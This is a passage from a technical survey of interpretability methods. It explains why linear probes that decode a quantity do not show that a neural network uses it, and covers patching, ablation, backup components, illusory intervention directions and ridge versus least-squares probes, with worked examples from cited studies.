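Probing a model at different points in training can add evidence about which algorithm it learned. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar. A starting symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands again, and a third round produces the 8 to 27 tokens of the sentence. The model receives every token except the last, which it has to predict. It never receives the symbols from the earlier rounds, which form the sentence's parse tree.

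The inside–outside algorithm is the best method for this task. Its upward pass calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch of tokens. Its downward pass then uses the rest of the sentence to discard false groupings and predict the missing token.

The model's loss fell in steps during training, and Parley calculated the expected loss at several of them. In this grammar, if the model knows that the last three tokens form a group, the first two narrow the third to about two candidates, so the expected loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If the last two tokens could instead form their own group, the expected loss rises to about 1.21. A model can reduce its loss from 1.21 to 0.69 by recognizing that the three tokens before the final three also form a complete group.

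The probe results matched this explanation. At the corresponding stage, probes could decode the hidden symbol above that earlier group but not yet the symbol above the group before it. They could decode that second symbol at the next stage and, at the last stage, a symbol higher in the tree that covered the first nine tokens. The sentences and the type of probe were the same throughout, so the changes must come from what the network had learned.

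Probe scores across layers also distinguished two kinds of training that led to almost the same loss. When every tree had the same shape, a three-layer network's prediction of the last token improved by one level of the grammar per layer. When the shapes varied, probes on networks with 6 or 12 layers could read the highest of the three hidden symbols by around the middle layer. The prediction kept improving through the second half of the layers, as it would if an upward pass through the tree came before a downward one.

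The different numbers of layers may account for some of this contrast. Three-layer networks never reached the lowest loss on trees of varying shape, so Parley couldn't compare the two successful solutions at that depth. The probe results also fit any method that first identifies groups of tokens and then predicts from them, even one that doesn't calculate the probabilities the inside–outside algorithm requires.

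### When every candidate scores well

A network could predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model by updating a belief state after each symbol or by applying fixed weights to a window of recent symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* looks for the second method in a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 64-dimensional activations, trained on a single process with three symbols. The paper encodes each window of eight symbols as a list of 24 zeros and ones, three per position. It fits a linear probe to predict this list from the activation, then multiplies the probe's output by the best weights for predicting the next symbol from the list.

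Before attention, this combination predicts poorly, as expected, because the activation contains no information about earlier symbols. After attention, it is about as accurate as the best linear predictor based on the window. The combined weights are also nearly equal to those of the network's output matrix.

This match is only limited evidence for the window method. If the probe is an ordinary least-squares fit, multiplying its output by fixed weights gives the same result as fitting a probe directly to the window method's predictions. A network that reached nearly the same predictions in another way would therefore produce a similar match, even if its activations didn't hold all 24 values. Better evidence for the window method is that the model attends mostly to a few recent tokens and that a single layer leaves little room for step-by-step updates.

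The study also tests Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model that has to infer each process from the symbols in its prompt, and compares probes for the states of several algorithms. One of these, the bigram method, predicts the next symbol from the current one alone. Its state was highly readable in both settings the study examines most closely.

In one setting, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction needs many earlier symbols. A probe could read the bigram method's state there, but patching it in had essentially no effect on the model's output. In the other setting, the current symbol almost reveals the hidden state, and patching worked for all of the algorithms, including the bigram method. The algorithms make nearly the same predictions in that setting, so even a successful intervention can't show which one the model uses.

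Patching in the window method's state had the strongest effect overall, and the study concludes that language models use something close to that method. But the study treats a set of scores for the next symbol as the method's state, and any algorithm has to compute such scores before the model can answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from changing the model's output directly rather than an earlier step in its calculation.

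## Does the model use the quantity that the probe reads?

A probe can read a quantity that the model doesn't use, as happened with the bigram method's state in Qwen-3-1.7B. The argument from "decodable" to "used" must therefore break down somewhere. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the quantity on new inputs, so the activations contain information about it.
2. The network has therefore computed the quantity and stored it there.
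3. Later layers read the stored quantity.
4. The answer depends on what they read, in the way the task requires.

A probe's good score on held-out data shows only that the quantity can be decoded from the activations. The network may never have computed the quantity, as with the product of prices in the toy pricing network. Even if the network has stored it, later layers may not read it, because they respond to some directions in the activation and ignore others. A layer may also read the quantity for a purpose other than producing the output being studied. For instance, it could use a running count to predict where a list ends, while the total that the model prints depends on something else.

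Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize the "decoder's dictum", the idea that decoding information from neural activity gives strong evidence of what that activity represents. They object that researchers rarely know which information a decoder uses. For example, decoders read the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from the region MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. The difference appears to come from a response bias that is present in the primary visual cortex but not in MT+.

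### Finding a digit in another base

*Represented Is Not Computed* tests the whole argument on a task with an exact formula. A transformer receives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and has to give the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*:

answer = ⌊*N* / *B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*. For *N* = 255 and *B* = 16, the steps are as follows.

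| *D* | *B*^*D* | *N*/*B*^*D* | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 15 |
| 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained three ten-layer networks on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks answered correctly 99.83 percent of the time on numbers and bases that had never occurred together in training. *N*, *B* and *D* appear in that order in the test prompts, so the activation at the *D* token can hold any combination of the three. The table compares the best linear probe for each step with a regression on the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D*.

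| Target | Where the probe did best | Probe R² | Raw-input R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*^*D* | *D* token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| *N*/*B*^*D* | *D* token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| *N*/*B*^*D*, rounded down | *D* token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The scores are consistent with the network evaluating the formula in steps, first the power, then the quotient and finally the answer, but probes could also read the power and the quotients from untrained copies of the networks, in some cases nearly as well. At the *D* token, training closed 98 percent of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for *B*^*D*, but never more than about 33 percent for the quotients.

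The raw-input regression is also a weak baseline, because it treats *D* as a number rather than a set of categories. In base 16, predicting the average quotient for each value of *D* would give an R² of 0.68, since the quotient is *N* itself when *D* is 0 and at most 62 otherwise. The probe for *B*^*D* could have scored perfectly by recognizing each combination of *B* and *D*. The probes' data cover only ten bases, which gives fewer than 60 combinations, the same combinations appear in the training and test portions, and each activation has 384 coordinates. The probe for the answer did best at the position where the network had just written the answer's first digit, so the probe could read part of its target directly.

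### What the digit token passes on

To find out what the network uses, the researchers first stopped the output positions from attending to the *D* token at selected layers.

| Layers blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 |
| 0–1 | 73.1 |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.1 |
| 4–9 | 99.8 |
| 2–9 | 91.0 |
| 1–9 | 35.1 |

Most of the information that the output uses from the *D* token therefore passes through attention at layer 1, which reads layer 0's output at that token. Probes can already read the quotients from layer 0's output there, so blocking attention can't show whether the output receives the quotients or only *D*.

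Patching can test whether the model uses the quantity that the probe reads. Attention passes information through two vectors at each earlier token, a key that determines how much attention the token gets and a value that holds the content. The researchers replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from the *D* token with those from another prompt, the donor, and left the rest of the run unchanged. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of the three inputs. In the example below, the original prompt has *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, so the answer is 15. The first three columns work through possible donors for this prompt, and the last gives the result over all test prompts.

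| Donor's change | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Answer if the output used that quotient | Result for all donors of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* = 100 | 6 | 6 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| *B* = 10 | 25 | 9 | Original answer in 100% of cases |
| *D* = 2 | 0 | 0 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

In the second row, the output would still apply the original base, so 25 would become 25 − 16 = 9. A quotient depends on all three inputs, so if the output relied on a quotient from the *D* token, donors with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer. Only donors with a different *D* changed it. The *D* token's activation contains something close to the quotient, but of the information it carries, only the digit position affects the answer.

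A search for the necessary attention links gave a similar result. Accuracy was still 93.4 percent when only about a fifth of the links were kept, and these links mostly carried *N*, *B* and *D* to the output positions by separate routes.

The experiments exclude only one route for the quotients, from the *D* token to the output. The network could still follow the formula if the output positions calculate a power, a quotient and a remainder themselves. The researchers didn't work out how those positions combine the three inputs.

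Other studies have also decoded variables with probes but found little evidence from interventions that the models use the probes' directions. When Dai and Fan shifted language models' activations along a probe's direction for a count, most answers did not change. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined recurrent networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Many task variables were linearly decodable, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones.

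### Matching brackets without using depth

In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent open bracket. The depth, or number of open brackets, after each of the six tokens is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on such strings. In four difficult versions of the task, with 20 to 40 types of bracket, linear probes recovered depth with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89. Removing the depth direction from the activations didn't reduce accuracy.

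The models relied on attention to find the matching bracket. At a closing bracket, the second layer's head gave more than 98 percent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 0.967, from almost perfect to almost zero, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

This measure of accuracy doesn't require the model to track depth. It counts how often the model picks the right type of closing bracket when the opening one is at least ten positions back, and the right type depends on the type of the opening bracket. Depth matters for predicting when the next bracket has to be a closing one, which happens once a string reaches the maximum depth of the training strings. The experiment didn't test whether the models use depth for that prediction.

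Sharma and colleagues also probed for the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The probe performed poorly even on ordinary test strings, with a correlation of 0.35 and a negative R². Removing the eight directions most closely aligned with the probe lowered accuracy by 0.015, compared with 0.485 for eight random directions.

An appendix to the paper gives evidence to the contrary. To choose where to attend, the head compares a query vector from the current position with the key vectors of earlier positions. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses the decodable structure. Both results can be true, because the probes were fitted to activations from after the last layer. If the other ablation was also done there, it came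 too late to affect where the head attended. However, they don't report removing random directions for comparison, so some of the drop could be due to general damage.

The mechanism also varied between training runs. One network reached similar accuracy by doing the matching in its first layer instead of its second.

### A count that matters before a probe can read it

An activation can also affect the answer even when a probe reads little from it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from that token. They trained the network to count 1 to 10 black shapes until it made no mistakes, then compared linear probes with patching at each of its 12 layers.

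In one experiment, Huang and Chang used an image of a square and a rectangle, and a second image with only the same square. They copied the square's activation from the run on the first image into the run on the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. An activation that described only the square should not have changed the answer, so it must have held some information about the rectangle, although probes at those layers recovered the count only poorly.

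| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Shape, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | About 90% or higher | Changes it |

The architecture explains part of this pattern. The answer comes from the CLS token, so information stored in the shape tokens can't affect it after the last attention step, even if a probe reads the count there accurately. The result for CLS in the middle layers doesn't prove that its count is useless, because later attention may overwrite the patched count with information from the shape tokens, which still come from the original image.

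The middle-layer shapes are the more surprising case, and they may carry only partial information about the count. When Huang and Chang used images with three or four shapes, patching moved the answer toward the right count but often didn't reach it. An activation that encodes only "more than one shape" could change the answer from 1 to 2 but barely help a probe that has to choose among ten counts. The evidence comes from one model and 20 pairs of images.

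A direction can also have a large effect on the model but carry little of the information that a probe looks for. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that intervening on one direction in Qwen3-VL-8B had a far greater effect than intervening on 100 random directions of the same size. The direction distinguished between two types of task only 54 percent of the time, compared with an average of 82.5 percent for random directions.

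### Why training produces unused variables

Training a language model adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of the next token, so it may seem wasteful for an activation to contain anything else. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* explains why this happens by dividing the training signal for any one activation into three parts:

total signal = direct + pre-cached + shared

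The direct part comes from predicting the next token at the activation's own position. The pre-cached part comes from later positions, which can attend to this position and benefit from the information stored there. The shared part arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if a calculation helps at one position, training strengthens it at all of them, including those where the model doesn't use the result.

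The effect appears in a toy task where the first half of each sequence is random and the second half repeats the first half's most common token. Probes could read the most common token so far during the first half, even though it doesn't help predict random tokens. The researchers then trained networks without the pre-cached signal and with separate weights for the two halves. Probes did worst on these networks, and restoring either the signal or the shared weights improved their scores.

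The study also covers a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read both the squares that affect which moves are legal next and the squares that don't, but they read the squares that matter more accurately. The researchers retrained the network and measured how far each part of the training signal pushed it toward its final representation of the squares. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, where positive values mean that a part pushed the network toward that representation.

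| Signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, and the network learned them through the other two signals, pre-caching and weight sharing. The network learns a pre-cached variable because later positions use it, so a variable that is useless for the next token may still be used. Only weight sharing explains how a variable can appear at a position where no later step needs it.

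Weight sharing could explain why probes can read the quotients in the base-digit networks. The output positions have to combine *N*, *B* and *D*, and the network applies the same feed-forward weights at the *D* token, where information about all three is available. *Represented Is Not Computed* raises this possibility but doesn't test it. One test would be to train networks with separate weights for the output positions. Weight sharing can't be the whole explanation, because probes could already read much of the quotients before training.

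### Why removing a quantity may change nothing

Interventions can also mislead. If removing a quantity leaves the answer unchanged, the network may not use that quantity, or it may have another copy. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe finds and measures how the model's behavior changes. They found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how important that property is to the task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), later researchers have also required the removal to be complete, leaving no usable trace of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact.

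Backup components make complete removal difficult. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small uses three attention heads to write the name "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, from an initial 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together has 1.9 times the effect of removing each group separately and adding the results.

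Researchers disagree about how this compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many such components are active all along and push against the main signal. They changed the signal in small steps, where λ = 1 is its normal strength, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer roughly follows a straight line:

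contribution = own part + *γ* × λ

If the slope *γ* is negative, a component's contribution rises as the main signal weakens, even if no backup switches on. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Whether a backup switches on or the slope is negative, the drop after an ablation can understate how much the model normally relies on what the researchers removed.

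Redundancy also leaves an alternative explanation for the base-digit result. When the donor had a different *N*, the original *N* still reached the output positions by a separate route. The network may have received a quotient from the *D* token but not used it when it conflicted with *N*, which would also have left the original answer unchanged. That seems unlikely because no answers changed, but patching one route at a time can't rule it out.

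A null result is informative only if the method could have revealed an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to use a probe to steer a model's written reasoning toward a different answer. The steering failed a validity check that the researchers had set in advance, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the quantity that the probe reads.

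### Why patching may succeed for the wrong reason

Patching can also create activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. If a network's normal activations fill a disk of radius *r* around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disk, 1.41*r* from its center. The same problem occurs with digits stored on a circle. If 0 is at (1, 0) and 2 is at (0.31, 0.95), copying only the first coordinate of 0 into 2 gives (1, 0.95), which represents no digit.

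Grant and colleagues found that several common methods of intervening on a model can produce activations unlike those it computes on normal inputs. These differences are harmless if later layers ignore them. But they can also activate a pathway that plays no role on normal inputs, and the model may then give the expected answer through that pathway.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. A probe could read *x* from the first unit, but that unit has no effect on the output. Changing the second unit would change the output, but it is always 0, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

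Suppose we take a run with *x* = 3 and replace its component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run with *x* = 5. The activation changes from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as in the *x* = 5 run. The patch produces this output without changing the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. The two runs differ in the first unit, and patching along (1, 1, 0) turns part of that difference into a change in the second unit, which affects the output.

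Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on sentences about Mary and John. They patched information about the order of the two names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Patching the whole activation inside one feed-forward block gave −8 percent, so the block seems to contribute nothing. But patching only the most effective direction that an optimizer found in the same activation gave 46.7 percent. This activation has 3,072 coordinates, which the block reduces to 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect the output. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 percent. In a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

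Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their toy example. Rotating the hidden coordinates gives an equivalent network in which the "illusory" direction is the one that carries the input. Calling a direction illusory therefore requires a reason to treat the original units as the real parts of the network. In GPT-2, the boundary between a feed-forward block and the residual stream provides such a reason.

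*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measured the risk by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts but could respond to unusual activations. Liu and Chen used an optimizer to find effective directions on a task where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", and 81 to 100 percent of the optimizer's successes depended mainly on the more easily detected kinds of planted pathway. On the same task, two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did worse than chance at separating these cases from genuine successes.

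The danger appears smaller in models without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30 percent on one grammatical task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented the optimizer from using the direction that normally carries the information. Their check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is abnormal.

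These false successes come mostly from directions optimized for their effect on the answer. A probe's direction is fitted to predict a quantity, so it is more likely that changing the activations along it will have no effect even though the model uses the quantity. Emneby and colleagues found that whether this happens depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

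## Why can an accurate probe point in a direction the model ignores?

A probe's weights have to pick up the target and cancel whatever else varies in the same coordinates. Suppose one coordinate holds a signal plus noise, *s* + *d*, and another holds only the noise, *d*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second coordinate contains no signal. When *s* rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation instead would raise the signal by 2 and lower the noise by 1.

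Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn brain researchers that a decoder's weights don't show where the signal is, so a surgeon who relied on them could cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives an uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. To address this, they calculate the covariance between each channel and the decoder's output, and call the result the activation pattern. In the example above, the pattern correctly points along (1, 0).

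Emneby and colleagues changed the activations of neural networks along probes' directions and found that ordinary least squares can produce accurate probes whose directions have almost no effect on the output. This happens because least squares can give very large weights to directions along which the activations hardly vary.

### Where the large weights come from

The derivation uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that the activations' positions along them are uncorrelated. Subtracting the averages from the activations and the target removes the constant. For one component, let *z*ⱼ be the position of example *j* along it, *f*ⱼ the example's target and *w* the probe's weight on the component. Expanding the squared error gives terms that mix the weights of different components, but these add up to zero because the positions are uncorrelated. Each weight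 can therefore be found separately, by minimizing

Σ(*w* *z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)² + λ*w*²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

2Σ*z*ⱼ(*w* *z*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ) + 2λ*w* = 0

Solving for *w* and dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples, *n*, gives

*w* = cov / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the variance of the activations along the component. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

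Even if a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. The covariance has a typical size of σσ_f/√*n*, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along the component and of the target. Least squares divides the covariance by σ², which gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ√*n*). This weight grows without limit as σ shrinks. Ridge regression prevents this because its denominator can't fall below λ/*n*.

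For example, take 10,000 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and an activation with two components. Later layers read only the first component.

| | Component the model reads | Nearly constant component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.001 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.9 | 0.01 (chance) |
| Covariance with the target | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.45 | 10 |
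| Weight with λ/*n* = 0.01 | 0.449 | 0.001 |

The nearly constant component contributes almost nothing to the unpenalized probe's predictions, typically 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, compared with 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 from the other component. But its weight of 10 largely determines the probe's direction, which is 87 degrees away from the component the model reads. R² is 0.81 with or without the penalty, so it can't be used to detect this difference in direction.

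Steering reveals when a probe points in a direction the model ignores. The smallest change that raises the unpenalized probe's reading by 1 adds 0.1 to the nearly constant component and only 0.0045 to the component the model uses, so the model's output hardly changes. For the ridge probe, the smallest such change adds 2.2 to the component the model uses.

### A direction trained on interventions

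To judge their probes, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a rotation of its activations. Each training step rotates the activations from a base run and a source run, copies one or more rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and reverses the rotation. The network then finishes the base run. Training adjusts the rotation until the output matches what a chosen algorithm would give if the corresponding variable had been swapped.

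A small network shows why the rotation matters. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if the two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, while (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first hidden value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run is meant to act like changing the first input to 1, which would make the answer "true", but the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. If the researcher undoes the rotation before copying, the swap changes only the first input, the sum becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true".

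The method can also succeed where there is no real mechanism to find. Geiger and colleagues tried it on networks with random weights. It failed when the hidden layer was small, but it could partly control the output when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A direction found this way is therefore a useful reference, but it may differ from the one the network normally uses.

### Belief states and birth years

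The first test used the network that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3, the process with three hidden states. For this process, the correct next-symbol probabilities are known for every belief state. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the belief states after all 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols. They then steered the activations until the probe's output matched a chosen belief state, and compared the network's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones for that state.

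The second test used Llama-2-7B and the names of 8,000 people born from 1900 to 1999. The probes predicted birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. For each pair of people, the researchers replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with the other person's, and had the model complete "[name] was born in 19". They then averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probability for each as the next digit, to get the predicted decade.

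In the table, intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the model's output after the intervention and the output the intervention should have produced. For Llama, the intervention should produce the decade of the person whose component was copied. Prediction error is also a mean squared error, with birth years rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Model and direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to alignment search |
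|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Mess3, the ridge probe's prediction error was about 42 times that of least squares, but its intervention loss was about 110 times lower. Steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect. If Emneby and colleagues had tested only that probe, they might have concluded that the network's predictions don't depend on the belief state. But they intervened just before the network's final matrix, so the ridge result doesn't show that the network uses one belief state to calculate the next.

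On Llama, intervening along the least-squares probe's direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The ridge probe and alignment search roughly halved that loss. Their directions were 26.3 degrees apart, which is close agreement because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually within about two degrees of perpendicular. The agreement is also informative because the ridge probes were fitted only to predict birth years, and the researchers used interventions only to choose among about a dozen penalties.

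Other checks support the explanation based on nearly constant directions. On Mess3, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. This component may come from layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so keeps one weighted sum of them constant, apart from rounding errors. On Llama, the researchers limited alignment search to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, and no combination it found had a meaningful effect on the output.

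High variance alone doesn't explain why ridge regression succeeds. The best ridge direction largely excludes Llama's first principal component, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction.

### Why held-out accuracy can miss the problem

Ordinary overfitting accounts for part of the Llama result. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to 80 percent of the names, the least-squares error rose from 0.05 on those names to 0.38 on the held-out names, while the ridge error barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. Most components' covariances with birth year were also consistent with chance. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had covariances within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 were outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance alone.

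On Mess3, the least-squares probe predicted new sequences more accurately than the ridge probe, with an error of 0.00043 compared with 0.0049, but it still couldn't steer the network. The main results on Mess3 include every possible sequence, weighted by its probability, so sampling noise can't explain the covariances there. Emneby and colleagues don't settle where these covariances come from. A small covariance that recurs in new data improves predictions whether or not the network uses the corresponding direction, and least squares gives that direction a large weight for the same reason as before.

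More data could make held-out scores misleading for Llama too. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the least-squares errors of 0.05 and 0.38 both imply an error of about 0.14 with unlimited data. That is half the ridge probe's error, so with enough names the least-squares probe would score better on held-out data. Its direction might also improve, but we couldn't tell from the score.

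### Choosing the penalty

Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting ridge probes with a range of penalties and keeping the probe whose interventions work best. On Llama, the best penalty was λ = 10,000 (λ/*n* = 1.25), which cuts the weight of every component with a variance below 1.25 by more than half. As the penalty increased, the training error rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again.

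A very large penalty can still leave the probe pointing partly along directions the model ignores. When λ/*n* is much larger than every variance, the denominator is nearly the same for all components, so the weights become nearly proportional to the covariances. The probe then points along the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend for finding the signal. This pattern shows where activity varies with the target, which can include directions that later layers ignore. On Llama, penalties that were too large turned the probe away from the direction found by alignment search.

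Haufe and colleagues also argue that regularization doesn't make a decoder's weights interpretable. In their simulations, the weights of an unpenalized classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. A squared-weight penalty, chosen for predictive accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.76, but the calculated activation patterns reached at least 0.96.

*RAPTOR* (2026) tunes the penalty for classifiers that will later supply steering directions, but selects it by accuracy on validation data. On Mess3, that criterion would favor the least-squares probe over the probe whose direction steers the model. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers a model of chemical structures, uses plain least squares because a penalty may rotate the fitted direction. A penalty does rotate it, but steering worked in both tests by Emneby and colleagues because of that rotation.

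### How far the result extends

The edits only partly controlled Llama's predictions. If every swap moved the predicted decade the same fraction of the way to its target, a fall in loss from 13.7 to 7.1 would correspond to a move of about 28 percent. The same calculation gives 32 percent for alignment search. But the loss would also fall by about half if an edit erased the birth year and the model always gave the average decade, and the loss alone can't rule this out. Heinzerling and Inui's steering results make this less likely, because stronger pushes generally produced later birth years in the larger Llama-2-13B.

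The evidence from language models covers only one model and one property, and Emneby and colleagues chose the penalties on the same data they used to score them. Their derivation shows why least squares can fail, but it doesn't guarantee that ridge regression will find a direction the model uses. The derivation also applies only to continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) varied a similar penalty on classifiers for newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The classifiers predicted either whether an answer is true or whether a review is positive. With a very large penalty, a classifier's direction becomes the difference between the average activations of the two classes. They compared all directions at steering strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated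 text by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best penalty for steering was larger than the best penalty for detection. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, so the steering effect lost by using the best detector depends on the concept.

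A penalty reduces the weight of directions with little variance, whether or not the model uses them. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) instead restricted their classifiers to the directions that most affect the output. Across four language models, this improved median steering performance by 17 to 118 percent and reduced detection accuracy by only 3 percent. The most effective directions also changed with the text, which may be one reason a single fixed direction gives only partial control.

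## What follows when a quantity is only partly recovered?

Many probes clearly beat their baselines but fall well short of recovering the quantity exactly. Even with a well-chosen penalty and every control in place, we can't tell from an intermediate score what the network stores, because very different encodings can produce the same score.

### Three codes with similar scores

Suppose a target *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, and three networks store it in different ways.

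One network stores a single bit, which records whether *x* is above one half. The best a probe can do is predict 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half. Within each half, *x* covers a range half as wide, so a quarter of the variance remains:

R² = 1 − (1/48) / (1/12) = 0.75

Another network stores *x* plus independent noise with one third of its variance, or 1/36. The score is then the share of the stored signal's variance that comes from *x*:

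R² = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/36) = 0.75

The last network stores the exact value as an angle, at the point (cos 2π*x*, sin 2π*x*). The cosine is the same for *x* and 1 − *x*, so it doesn't help a linear probe. The sine has a variance of 1/2 and a covariance with *x* of −1/(2π). The best linear prediction is 1/2 − sin(2π*x*)/π, which gives

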